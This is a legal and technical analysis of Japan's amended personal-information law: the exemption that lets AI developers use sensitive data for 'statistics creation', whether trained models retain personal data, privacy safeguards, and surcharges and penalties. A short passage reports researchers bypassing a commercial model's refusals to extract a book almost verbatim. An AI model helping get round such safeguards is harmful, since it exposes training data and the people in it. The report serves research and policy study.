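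The company must first decide how it will use the sensitive information. It meets the condition if it will use the information only to train the model and the training counts as statistics creation. If it also plans to build a search tool that produces profiles of named people, it fails the condition, and collecting the information without consent would breach Article 20(2) unless one of the old exceptions applied.

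The developer then considers what data it needs. It has no reason to seek out patient support groups for a general model, so it excludes sites that consist mainly of such material and filters the rest. If it instead searched for pages about named people's psychiatric histories, it would have trouble showing that it needed them.

Before the crawler starts, the company publishes its name and a description of the training. If it published this notice a week late, the exemption would not cover the sensitive information it collected during that week.

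The crawler may copy a public post in which a woman describes her brother's cancer. The collection remains lawful even if she deletes the post the next day, because the post was public when the company copied it. The exemption does not apply if the crawler uses a borrowed password to enter a members-only forum for cancer patients, because the information there is not public.

While the company holds the pages, it keeps the notice online and restricts access to the data. Six months later its engineers want to train a second model that summarises medical articles. Watanabe and colleagues think that a new model with a very different purpose would probably need a new notice. The company can meet this requirement by publishing the change before training begins. If its sales department asks for a list of people who appear to have diabetes, making the list would breach Article 30-2(4) even with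 a new notice, because it is not statistics creation.

Another developer then asks to buy a copy of the pages. The company may supply the sensitive information in them only if its notice mentions such sharing and both companies meet the conditions of the sharing route. The buyer may not pass that information on. The company must delete the sensitive information once it no longer needs the pages for the announced training.

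Article 30-2(4) restricts only the sensitive information that the company collected under the exemption, while ordinary personal information in the same pages stays under the looser general rules. Watanabe and colleagues advise developers to manage the two separately. This is difficult, and a company that could reliably pick out every sensitive sentence would hardly need the exemption. The safest course is probably to apply the stricter limits to the entire collection.

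### An example: two hospitals and a model developer

Suppose two hospitals together have records of 120,000 patients. A developer wants to train a model to find patterns in chest X-rays and test results that precede severe pneumonia. The table shows the project from planning to deletion, assuming this training counts as statistics creation.

| Step | What the parties should do | What would be a breach |
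|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer plans to use the records only to train the model | The developer also plans to score individual patients for an insurer |
| Need | The hospitals send X-rays, test results and outcomes, and delete names and addresses from their tables | A hospital sends the names too, because deleting them is extra work |
| Notice | Each hospital and the developer publish their names and describe the training | One hospital publishes nothing |
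| Agreement | Each hospital agrees in writing with the developer that it is providing the records under Article 30-2(5) | The parties sign a general research contract that does not make this clear |
| Use | The developer trains the announced model | It also trains a model of kidney disease without a new notice |
| Passing on | A supervised contractor labels the X-rays for the developer | The developer gives the records to another AI company |
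| Deletion | The developer deletes the records when it no longer needs them | It keeps them in case they become useful |

If only one hospital fails to publish a notice, its transfer is unlawful, but the other hospital's can still be lawful. If both hospitals comply but the developer later trains the kidney model, the developer breaches its duty under Article 30-2(9). It can avoid this by publishing the change together with the hospitals beforehand.

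Doctors have a duty of confidentiality separate from the APPI. The health ministry told parliament that sharing records under the exemption does not automatically excuse a breach of this duty. Meeting the exemption's conditions counts in a hospital's favour, but whether a breach is excused depends on all the circumstances. A hospital therefore has to assess each transfer under both the APPI and the duty of confidentiality, and meeting the APPI's conditions may not be enough to reassure its doctors.

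Some patients will have visited both hospitals, and the developer may want to join their records. Watanabe says the exemption is unlikely to allow matching the same person's records across services, because this produces information about an individual. This objection is strong if the developer keeps the joined records as patient profiles. It is weaker if the records are joined only to build a model that contains no information about any patient, since the Commission defended the exemption by pointing to the need to analyse several businesses' data together. The hospitals should settle whether the developer may match patients before the transfer, because this also affects the test of need. Matching requires some way to recognise patients, though the hospitals could provide codes instead of names.

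Finally, the developer will want to license its model to other hospitals. The ban on sharing data does not cover information with no remaining link to any individual, so a model that contains only general patterns is exempt. But Watanabe and colleagues warn that developers cannot assume every trained model qualifies. Whether a model does depends on how much of the original data remains in it and whether someone could recover that data.

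### The change for public bodies

Public bodies needed a smaller change because they could already provide personal information to others solely for making statistics. The reform widens this exception to "statistics creation", which can include AI development. For example, a city could already give residents' health-check results to a company that would only calculate illness rates by age and district. Under the new rule, it can also give them to a company that will train a model, if the training counts as statistics creation.

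Public bodies can also receive data through the sharing route. The government confirmed in parliament that a local government could obtain unpublished, named medical histories without the patients' consent if it used them only for statistics creation. Parallel rules in the law's public-sector chapter require the local government to publish what it will do with the records. A business that handles them afterwards may use them only for the announced work.

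## Which AI development counts as making statistics

The statistics exemption applies only to statistics creation, which Article 2(13) of the amended APPI defines without mentioning AI. The Commission's January 2026 policy refers to AI development "that can be classed as statistics creation", which is circular. The government later confirmed in parliament that AI development can qualify. But as Watanabe points out in a July guide to the new law, not every stage of every project does, so a company has to check each stage against the definition.

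### The definition

Under Article 2(13), a business creates statistics when it takes a large amount of information, extracts information about its elements, analyses this by classification, comparison or other means, and so produces information about the trends or properties of the whole. The result must not be information about an individual, and the activity must be of a kind that the Commission rules list as unlikely to harm people's rights and interests.

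The clause sets no minimum for a "large amount". According to Watanabe, an analysis of 100,000 people's purchases qualifies, but a judgement about one person's creditworthiness does not.

Training a model fits the requirement of analysis fairly well. To train a language model, a developer runs a program that predicts the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. After billions of adjustments, the parameters reflect patterns in the whole collection of text.

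The result must describe trends or properties, so merely tidying up records does not count as making statistics. For example, if a company converts 50,000 handwritten patient files into a searchable database, the result is still a set of individual patient files.

"Information about an individual" is a wider term than personal information because it includes information about people whom nobody can identify. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI)*, written while the bill was pending, paraphrases the limit on what counts as a statistic too loosely, as excluding only personal information. A hospital record without identifying details is no longer personal information, but it still describes one patient, so it is not a statistic. A credit score attached to a cookie ID is not a statistic for the same reason.

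Under the low-risk limit, the Commission can exclude work that meets the other requirements. Watanabe thinks the limit rules out analysis meant for discriminating against, selecting or soliciting people. Very detailed tables can also fail it. If a table breaks down an illness by village, age and month, one cell may contain a single person whom the neighbours can recognise. In a May newsletter, Watanabe recommends setting a minimum cell size and merging cells that fall below it. A model can expose a patient with a rare disease in a similar way, but developers can't apply a minimum cell size to it because it has no cells.

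Watanabe and colleagues explain that finished statistics were already outside the APPI before the reform because they are not about any individual. The old law did not specify how to treat the large-scale analysis, such as AI training, that comes before the result. The new definition covers this analysis within its limits.

### The model and its answers

The Commission secretariat's outline of 1 October 2026 is more specific. It describes statistics creation as making AI models or statistics from which the link to specific individuals has been removed, with arrangements to prevent misuse. In AI development, the model therefore has to pass the test.

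This leaves a problem that ordinary statistics do not have, because a model, unlike a table of illness rates, produces new information each time someone uses it. The parameters of a model that predicts pneumonia may reflect only general patterns in X-rays, but when a doctor enters a patient's X-ray, the model's answer is information about that patient.

Watanabe's test is whether the output "returns to the individual". The government similarly told parliament that scoring individuals, or using the data for advertising or sales aimed at individuals, is outside the definition even if a company calls it statistics or AI training. But this does not fully settle whether a company may use the exemption to train a model that someone will later use to score other people.

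The definition has two plausible readings. Under the stricter one, training a model only to score loan applicants falls outside the definition because the company's purpose is not really to find trends. Under the looser one, the training qualifies because the company uses past customers' records only to find general patterns, and the scores concern new applicants, whose data it handles under the ordinary rules.

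The looser reading fits the text better, since Article 2(13) concerns what the business creates from the original information. One of the government's answers also supports it. Members of parliament asked how the law would control the use of AI development results in hiring, lending, insurance and pricing. According to Watanabe, the government pointed to the existing ban on improper use in Article 19 and to laws against discrimination in particular fields. If the exemption already ruled out training models for these uses, the government could have said so. Still, the Commission could adopt the stricter reading in its rules by using the low-risk limit.

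### Five kinds of AI system

Official statements establish that AI development can qualify as making statistics, that the model must have no remaining link to specific individuals, and that scoring people or targeting them with advertising does not qualify. All other points depend on lawyers' readings of the text.

| System | Likely position | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a general language model | Qualifies if the finished model has no link to individuals | Official statements on AI development in general, and lawyers' readings |
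| Fine-tuning on individuals' histories | Depends on whether the aim is a general skill or the treatment of particular people | Lawyers' readings |
| Looking up personal records to answer questions | Does not qualify | Lawyers' readings, closely based on the text |
| Medical risk predictor | Training may qualify; a prediction about a patient does not | Official statements on individual scoring; the position on training is uncertain |
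| Hiring or credit score | Scoring does not qualify; training the model is uncertain | Official statements on individual scoring, and lawyers' readings |

**Pre-training** is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text. Watanabe thinks it can qualify as making statistics. Legal 500 reports a general expectation that typical training will meet the definition, and predicts that companies will have more trouble meeting the exemption's conditions. Legal 500 is probably right about pre-training, which is the easiest case.

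**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller dataset to adapt a model to a task. Watanabe warns that fine-tuning on the preferences or behaviour of particular people can turn into using information about individuals. Whether it does depends largely on the purpose. A bank might fine-tune a model on 200,000 customer conversations to teach it the general skill of explaining mortgages clearly. But if the bank wants the model to store what each customer earns and which arguments persuade them, it is building customer profiles.

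In **retrieval**, the developer connects a finished model to a database. When a user asks a question, the system finds relevant records and adds them to the model's input. The records stay whole, and the system's purpose is to return them. If a hospital's assistant looks up Mrs Tanaka's test results to answer a question about her, no reading of "trends or properties" covers that use. A retrieval system that searches only published illness rates does not raise this problem.

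**Medical risk predictors** are harder to classify. Watanabe says only that a system that estimates each person's health risk and shows it to them needs careful examination. The two hospitals and the developer in the pneumonia example would have a good argument that their training qualifies, because it looks for patterns across 120,000 patients. But without another legal basis, such as consent, they could not use the shared records to tell the hospitals which of those patients are at high risk, even though this might be the most useful thing to do with the records.

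Watanabe thinks a system that **scores individual job candidates** falls outside the exemption in principle, and one that **estimates a person's creditworthiness** either falls outside it or is high-risk. A company that trained a model on shared records and then scored people in those records would clearly break the rules. If it scored only new applicants, whether it broke them would depend on which of the two readings the Commission adopts. The same uncertainty applies to JANE's proposal that companies in a group pool customer records to build an advertising algorithm.

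Lawyers' readings are not always consistent either. In the May newsletter, Watanabe writes that a data firm is not creating statistics when it reuses its clients' data to train its own AI model. According to the July guide, however, training a general model can qualify as creating statistics. The reuse is better seen as a breach of the limits on purpose, even if the training would have qualified by itself, because the firm received the data for other announced work.

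### Whether a trained model still contains people's data

In its February 2025 paper, the Commission justified the exemption by arguing that statistics with no link to specific people are unlikely to harm them. This is clearly true of an average age, but less clearly of a language model that can write several accurate sentences about a named person. Whether such a model counts as statistics also affects whether its developer may license the finished model to others.

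Expert witnesses in both houses of parliament objected that training a foundation model, a large general model that others adapt, does not anonymise data. Training on personal data does not automatically remove that data from the model. According to Watanabe's summary of the debate, the government replied that the exemption requires businesses to process the data until they are no longer about individuals, which goes further than anonymisation, so the risk of re-identification is extremely low. This reply describes what the law requires, but does not address the witnesses' point about what training actually does.

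#### Memorisation

A model has memorised a text if it can reproduce the text from its parameters, without looking it up. Researchers usually test this by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the original words.

Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested more than a dozen models whose parameters are public. They divided books into short overlapping passages and measured how likely each model was to complete a passage exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce a passage of roughly 35 to 40 words more than half the time. But the models had not memorised most of the books, and results varied widely between models.

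So parameters can contain long stretches of training text, even though no sentence is stored in them in readable form. The study shows that memorisation is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often models memorise text about private people. A famous novel is copied and quoted many times on the web, while a blog post about a brother's cancer may appear only once.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that memorisation is rare. The researchers trained hundreds of small language models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and estimated that each could store at most about 3.6 bits of information about its training data per parameter. Once the models reached this limit, they memorised less about individual examples and relied more on general patterns.

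At this limit, a larger model with 8 billion parameters could store roughly 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), it has room for only about 0.002 bits per token, and storing ordinary text takes at least several hundred times as much. The model can therefore retain at most a tiny fraction of its training text.

But that fraction is not a random sample. Morris and colleagues found that the most heavily memorised texts tended to contain rare words, often because they were in a language uncommon in the training data. Names, addresses and unusual diagnoses are also rare words. A model that memorises an average of 0.002 bits per token could still store a great deal about a few people and almost nothing about most.

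#### Inference

The government and the witnesses also discussed membership inference, in which someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can reveal something sensitive even if the model doesn't reproduce any text. If a developer trained a model only on psychiatric patients' records, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the data also learns that he was a psychiatric patient.

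*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested a demanding method on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The method worked better than guessing, but in realistic conditions it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports the government's view for large general models, at least on average, though a few people may again be much easier to detect.

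A model can also infer personal traits that it was never given. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab et al. (2023) had language models infer details such as location, income and sex from comments by 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The model needed no record of these users in its training data, because it could draw on general facts, such as which cities have a certain kind of traffic junction.

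A model that has learned only general patterns can still guess that a particular person is ill, just as an experienced doctor can. This kind of inference is consistent with the Commission's premise, but it weakens the argument that a model with no link to individuals poses little risk to them. The harm comes from the later use of the model, which the exemption mostly leaves to other rules.

#### How well the premise holds up

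The Commission's premise is most convincing for a large model trained on public web pages. Such a model can retain very little of its training text, and someone who wants to read a public blog post can usually find it more easily with a search engine than by extracting it from the model. An exception is a post that its author has since deleted.

The premise is weaker for shared hospital records. These datasets are much smaller, so a model has more capacity for each record, and developers often train on the same records many times. Some patients also have rare combinations of conditions. Because the records are unpublished, a leak from the model could reveal something that nobody outside the hospital knew. The case for dropping consent is therefore weakest for the most sensitive data. However, a model that outputs only a risk figure is much less likely to reveal a doctor's notes than one that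 writes text.

### What technical safeguards can do

The government wants businesses to use privacy-enhancing technologies, and said the Commission would study how well they work and how to encourage them. Watanabe stresses combining measures before, during and after training. The amended law does not require any particular technique, and the available techniques protect against different risks.

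**Removing duplicates** is the simplest method. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Deleting copies takes fairly little work and may even improve a model. But it misses news articles that describe the same conviction in different words, and it does not protect a sensitive text that appears only once.

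**Pseudonymisation** removes names and other direct identifiers or replaces them with codes. If a model then memorises a record, the output at least contains no name. In free text, however, a patient's job, village and rare disease may still identify them. Like anonymisation, pseudonymisation can also remove details that a developer needs.

AI has also made pseudonyms less reliable. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match pseudonymous online profiles that belonged to the same person. At best, they found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of their proposed matches correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy. The people in the study had written a lot about themselves. Many patients' files contain less personal detail, but long medical notes can be just as revealing.

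**Output filters** check a model's answers and block those that seem to contain personal information. They require few resources, and a developer can add them after training. But they leave the model's parameters unchanged, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter. Filters can also block harmless answers, such as those about a politician's public record.

Refusals and filters can also be bypassed. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025. After bypassing the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. They recovered about 77% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue. Good safeguards reduce how much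 text can be extracted, but they do not remove the text from the model.

**Differential privacy** is the only one of the four that gives a mathematical guarantee about the model itself. The developer limits how much any one training example can change the parameters, then adds random noise. Take a dataset D, a second dataset D′ that differs from it by one example, and any set of possible results S. A training method M is differentially private if

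P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) measures how much one example can affect the result, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where this limit does not hold. If ε is also small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the example, so the model cannot reveal much about that example.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained from scratch using this method. Google set ε at 2, so including one example could make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. Google detected no memorisation when it gave the model the beginnings of training texts. The method reduced performance, leaving the model about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covered each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone mentioned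 in a hundred passages had much weaker protection.

That is a serious drawback for a company trying to build a competitive language model. It may be acceptable for a hospital model with a narrow task, though noise tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, such as patients with rare diseases.

The government also mentioned federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own computers and sends out only parameter updates, and computation on encrypted data. Both reduce the risk that someone steals or misuses the records during training, but neither by itself stops the model from memorising them. Developers can also try "unlearning", which alters a trained model to remove the influence of certain data, but they have no general way to prove that it worked.

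According to Watanabe, the government said that a business that has taken the necessary and reasonable technical measures does not automatically break the rules, or owe a surcharge, if some link to individuals survives. It gave rare combinations of traits, unstructured data and membership inference as examples of how this could happen. This is fair to developers, since no one can promise perfect removal. But it turns a requirement about the finished model into one about the developer's efforts, and those efforts don't help a patient whose record leaks from the model anyway. The government also decided against checks before training and compulsory outside audits, so the developer will usually be the first to judge whether its own efforts were enough.

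### Europe's test for an anonymous model

European regulators have addressed the same question more directly. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a large language model does not store personal data, because its parameters represent relations between fragments of words, and these fragments on their own have no link to a particular person. This is a legal argument for the Commission's premise.

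The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected such a general answer in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). Ireland's regulator had asked it when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside EU privacy law. The Board answered that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to be anonymous, two probabilities must be insignificant:

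- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

The regulator must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. The Board wants developers to document how they chose and cleaned their data, how they trained the model, and how well it resisted known attacks. It also said a model designed to provide information about people in its training data, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

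The EU test depends on the remaining risk. A developer whose model still leaks personal data fails it, however careful the developer was, whereas the Japanese government would look at whether the developer took reasonable measures. The Board gave no figure for an "insignificant" probability, so European developers are also uncertain about whether their models pass. France's regulator, the CNIL, issued guidance in July 2025 on how to analyse and document a model's status.

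On 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, and that much depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. The ruling may help a company that uses someone else's model and cannot realistically extract anything from it, although the case was not about AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the definition of personal data. The Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject this change, arguing that it would narrow the definition too much.

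Courts have also disagreed about what a model contains, though in copyright cases. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs, since simple prompts could make the models reproduce them. The technologies and laws differed, so the rulings do not strictly conflict. But the Munich court's reasoning would make it harder for a Japanese developer to argue that its model contained only statistics if the model reproduced a patient's notes on request.

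## Fines, orders and criminal penalties

The statistics exemption replaces people's consent with conditions, and businesses are mostly responsible for checking their own compliance, so the consequences of breaking those conditions matter a lot. Under the old law, the Commission usually responded to violations with advice.

### The Commission's enforcement record

The Commission's mildest measures are guidance and advice, such as the 2023 notice to OpenAI. The next step is a recommendation, which formally tells a business to end a violation and put things right. Ignoring a recommendation is not a crime. Under the old rules, the Commission could follow it with an order only if the business had ignored it without good reason and serious harm to people's rights was imminent. Disobeying an order is a crime. In urgent cases the Commission can skip the recommendation and issue an emergency order,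 but according to Uga it had done so only once in 20 years.

That one emergency order came in fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026. Watanabe and Koshida summarised the year's figures for businesses in a July 2026 newsletter:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach reports handled | 19,056 | 17,139 |
| Guidance and advice | 395 | 455 |
| Recommendations | 1 | 2 |
| Orders | 0 | 1 |

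Some English reports give higher totals because they include public bodies. Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* counts 19,417 breaches, and MLex's *Japan privacy regulator highlights law review, fewer breach notifications* (2026) counts 506 cases of guidance and advice.

On 16 May 2025, the Commission issued the order, together with a recommendation, to Business Planning, a company that deals in lists of names. The company had supplied personal information even though it knew the recipient might break the law, which exposed the people on its lists to calls from fraud gangs. It had also failed to keep the required records of its transfers. In September, the Commission made a recommendation to a second broker, Chuo Business Service, for similar conduct.

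The law expressly provides for naming a business only if it disobeys an order. Watanabe and Koshida explain that, in practice, the Commission often names businesses that receive a recommendation, and sometimes those that receive only guidance. It did this in fiscal 2025 when a widely used service was likely to harm people, or when a business kept breaking the law on purpose. For a well-known company, the publicity probably matters more than the guidance.

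The low number of orders does not by itself show that the Commission is too lenient. About 94% of the breaches reported by businesses affected 1,000 people or fewer, and in roughly 9,000 cases someone had handed or sent material to the wrong person. Guidance is a reasonable response to a mistake such as a pharmacy giving a customer someone else's prescription.

But the Commission also has few people to investigate anything more serious. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 lists an authorised staff of 237 and a budget of about 4.1 billion yen. There is one authorised position for every 82 breach reports, and the staff also supervise the use of Japan's national identity numbers, negotiate with foreign regulators and run a telephone advice line, which received 8,073 complaints about businesses that year.

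### When a business owes a surcharge

The surcharge is in the new Articles 148-3 to 148-17. In its January 2026 policy, the Commission aimed it at businesses that collect large amounts of personal information and make substantial profits by abusing or supplying it, because orders and criminal penalties had not deterred them enough. The surcharge therefore covers only certain violations that can bring in money:

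| Violation | Example |
|---|---|
| Giving personal information to someone likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination | A broker supplies a list of elderly people to a fraud gang |
| Using personal information at the request of such a person | A data firm picks out the easiest targets for the gang |
| Obtaining personal information by deceit or other improper means, and then using it | A company runs a fake survey and uses the answers to sell loans |
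| Giving personal data to a third party without the required consent | An app company sells its users' records to an advertiser |
| Breaking the limits of the statistics exemption | A developer receives hospital records to train a model, then sells them |

A violation on this list leads to a surcharge only if the case also meets three conditions:

1. The business failed to take due care to prevent the violation.
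2. The violation involved the data of more than 1,000 people.
3. The harm to people's rights and interests was more than minor.

The government told parliament that due care depends on the size of the business, the kind and amount of data, and how the business handles it, and promised to explain its approach in guidelines. In a July guide, Watanabe expects the Commission to look at how a business reviews projects, drafts contracts, restricts access, trains staff and audits its work. A business will need records of all this, because it avoids the surcharge only if the Commission accepts that it took due care.

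The third condition is the vaguest. Selling medical histories to an insurer clearly does more than minor harm, but an advertiser's use of 50,000 people's grocery purchases may not, since each person may see only a few different advertisements. If the Commission assesses the harm to each person separately, this condition could exclude many cases that meet the 1,000-person threshold.

The list also has a gap that matters for web crawling. A developer can owe a surcharge if it collects sensitive information under the exemption and then misuses it. If it instead crawls that information without consent and without publishing the notice the exemption requires, it breaches Article 20(2), which is not on the list. It then apparently owes no surcharge for the collection unless the Commission can show that it used deceit or other improper means. It could still owe one for later violations, such as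 selling the data without consent.

Contractors that use clients' data for their own purposes will breach a new duty that is not on the list either. The same is true of businesses that misuse contact details or cookie IDs that do not identify anyone. But Watanabe points out that the Commission may still be able to impose a surcharge if the information turns out to be personal in practice.

The surcharge applies only to violations committed after the main part of the law takes effect, which must happen by July 2028. A business that starts selling data unlawfully before that part takes effect and continues afterwards can owe a surcharge for the later sales, according to the April guide from Watanabe's law firm.

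### How much it pays

The surcharge equals the money or other financial benefit that the business received for committing the violation or for stopping it. A website that publishes people's debts and charges them to take the page down would fall under the second case. The surcharge does not depend on the business's turnover.

The surcharge starts from the amount the business gained. It is higher for a business that has received a surcharge order before and lower for one that reports its own violation to the Commission. Unlike in a system with large fines, only repeat offenders have to pay more than they received, and a business that reports itself can keep part of the proceeds. This may be worthwhile if the Commission would otherwise never have found out, but it conflicts somewhat with the aim of preventing businesses from profiting from violations.

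Watanabe expects it to be hard to work out which gains a violation caused. The gain from selling records is clear, because the buyer pays for the records. It is less clear in AI development, as with the developer that received hospital records for a pneumonia model and also used them to train a kidney model without announcing it. The developer misused the data, but its customers paid for a finished model, which also depended on its engineers' work, its computers and probably other data.

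The Commission could treat all the revenue from the kidney model as the gain, or only the part that came from the misused records. If it reads "in return for" narrowly, it might find no gain. The surcharge would then have little effect on the companies that the exemption is meant to help, since most AI developers want to use data rather than resell them. The Commission will therefore need to explain in its guidelines how to calculate the gain when a company misuses data internally.

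### An example with numbers

Suppose a firm receives 50,000 patients' records from a hospital under the sharing route. It has announced that it will train a model, but it sells the records to a company that markets food supplements, for 200 yen each. The payment is

50,000 × 200 yen = 10,000,000 yen

The sale breaks the ban on passing on shared data. It involves more than 1,000 people, and the harm is more than minor because the buyer now knows about their illnesses. The firm acted on purpose, so it cannot claim to have taken due care. The surcharge is 10 million yen.

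The Commission mentions no deduction for costs in its policy, so if the firm spent 3 million yen preparing the records for sale, it seems to end up 3 million yen worse off than if it had done nothing. The firm would owe more than 10 million yen if it had received a surcharge order before, and less if it had itself reported the sale.

Small changes to the facts can reduce the surcharge to nothing:

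| Case | Payment received | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| The firm sells 50,000 records at 200 yen | 10 million yen | 10 million yen |
| It sells 900 records at 200 yen | 180,000 yen | None |
| It sells 900 records at 20,000 yen | 18 million yen | None |
| Hackers steal the 50,000 records because of the firm's poor security | None | None |
| The firm paid the hospital 5 million yen and lied about its plans | 5 million yen, received by the hospital | The hospital owes 5 million yen or nothing, depending on its care |

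#### Only 900 people

The surcharge threshold is based on the number of people affected, regardless of how much the firm gains. For example, if a firm sold the records of 900 patients with a rare disease for 20,000 yen each, it could earn 18 million yen without owing a surcharge. The sale would still be unlawful, and the Commission could order the firm to stop.

A dishonest firm might also try to avoid the surcharge by selling 50,000 records in batches of 900. Under its policy, the Commission counts the people involved in "the act", but the policy does not define when several sales count as one act. To prevent this kind of avoidance, the Commission should add up sales that belong to the same scheme.

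#### A leak caused by poor security

Now suppose the firm keeps its promise to use the records only for training, but leaves a known flaw in its network equipment unrepaired for a year, and hackers copy everything. The firm has broken its duty to keep the data secure. This duty is not on the list, so the firm owes no surcharge, no matter how careless it was or how many patients the leak affects, even if it saved 20 million yen by not hiring security staff.

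#### A deceived provider

In the last case, the exemption never applied because the firm planned to sell the records and lied to the hospital. The hospital therefore gave personal data to a third party without consent, which is on the list.

A member of the upper house asked the government about a provider deceived in this way. According to Watanabe, the government replied that a provider that took due care would probably owe nothing, but one that simply took the recipient's word could owe a surcharge. Watanabe advises providers to check and record the recipient's plans and safeguards, and to include in the contract audit rights, a duty to report problems and a right to end the arrangement. Watanabe also advises them to check regularly after the transfer that the recipient's work still matches the public notice.

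This is much more than the exemption formally requires, which is one sentence in a contract. Providers may therefore check whom they are dealing with more because they could face a surcharge than because of the exemption's own conditions.

But this works only for providers that are paid. The hospital's surcharge equals what the hospital itself received, not counting the firm's 10 million yen. A hospital that gives its records away to support research receives nothing, so it would pay no surcharge even if it were careless.

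### Orders and requests to other companies

The reform also lets the Commission issue orders earlier. If a business ignores a recommendation, the Commission will be able to issue an order when it finds a risk of harm to people's important rights and interests, and will no longer have to wait until the harm is imminent. It will be able to issue an emergency order once the harm is imminent, even if it has not yet happened.

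Uga welcomes this but would go further. Information that has spread online is almost impossible to remove completely, so a delay of a few weeks can make an order pointless. Uga therefore sees no need for a recommendation to be the normal first step, and thinks the Commission could still handle minor cases flexibly through guidance and advice. This argument is persuasive for leaks and unlawful websites, where speed matters most, but weaker for disputes over whether a model still contains personal data, because a recommendation lets the developer respond before it risks committing a crime.

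Besides ending a violation, the Commission will be able to use recommendations and orders to require a business to notify the people affected, publish what happened or take other steps to protect them. According to the April guide, an order could specify whom the business must tell, what it must tell them and by when.

In the example, the Commission could make the firm write to all 50,000 patients. This would help the patients more than the surcharge, because it would warn them about the supplement company and let them consider suing. The postage alone would cost the firm several million yen. But the firm may not have the patients' addresses if the hospital removed them before sharing the records, which the exemption encourages. Then the firm would probably have to publish an announcement or notify patients through the hospital.

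Article 148-2 lets the Commission ask other companies to help stop a violation. It can ask companies that provide the violator with servers or cloud storage, and services such as search engines. These requests are useful when the Commission cannot find the violator or the violator ignores it.

In fiscal 2025, the Commission dealt with a website whose operator had collected the names of people reported in the news as sex offenders and put them on a map. It found that the site broke the rules on improper use and on providing data to third parties, even though the information came from published news. Under the reform, if the operator of a similar site refused to act, the Commission could ask the hosting company to take the site offline and a search engine to stop listing it.

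The companies do not have to comply. Uga thinks the law should have allowed orders, because these companies indirectly support serious violations even if they break no rules themselves. The April guide notes that the law also leaves open how a request affects a company's liability. A hosting company might face a claim from its customer if it removes a site, or from the people named on the site if it leaves it up. Large companies will probably follow most requests anyway, but the hosts that unlawful sites choose may be the least willing to cooperate.

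### Criminal penalties

Most violations of the APPI are not crimes in themselves, so a business can usually avoid prosecution by stopping when the Commission tells it to. There was already an exception for people who supply or steal a database of personal information for illicit gain. The reform makes this offence broader and the penalties heavier, and adds a new offence:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
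| Wrongfully supplying or stealing a database: maximum penalty | 1 year in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen | 2 years or 1 million yen |
| Purpose that makes this a crime | Illicit gain | Illicit gain, or harming the person concerned or someone else |
| Wrongfully acquiring personal information | No separate offence | 2 years or 1 million yen |

These maximums come from Watanabe's July guide to the enacted law. The April guide to the bill gave three years or 5 million yen for wrongful supply and one year or 1 million yen for wrongful acquisition. Parliament did not change the bill, so at least one set of figures is wrong. Readers who need the exact maximums can find them in the official text.

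The wider purpose covers people who leak data out of spite. An employee who publishes a former partner's medical records to humiliate them will now commit the offence, even if they make no money from it, provided the records come from such a database. The change will also better protect businesses against departing staff who take customer lists to damage their old employer.

The new offence in Article 180 applies to someone who acquires personal information by deception, violence or threats, or by interfering with the holder's control over it. The person must also be seeking illicit gain or intending to harm someone. Previously, prosecutors often had to wait until a thief used the data or passed it on. According to the April guide, interfering with the holder's control could include getting around access restrictions, exploiting a software flaw or misusing a work computer.

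The new offence could affect AI developers that collect data aggressively. A crawler that uses a borrowed password to enter a patients' forum already falls outside the exemption, and its operator may now be committing a crime if it also seeks illicit gain. Courts will have to decide whether training a commercial model counts as illicit gain if only the way the company obtained the data was unlawful. An ordinary crawl of public pages involves neither deception nor a breach of access controls, so the offence should not deter it.

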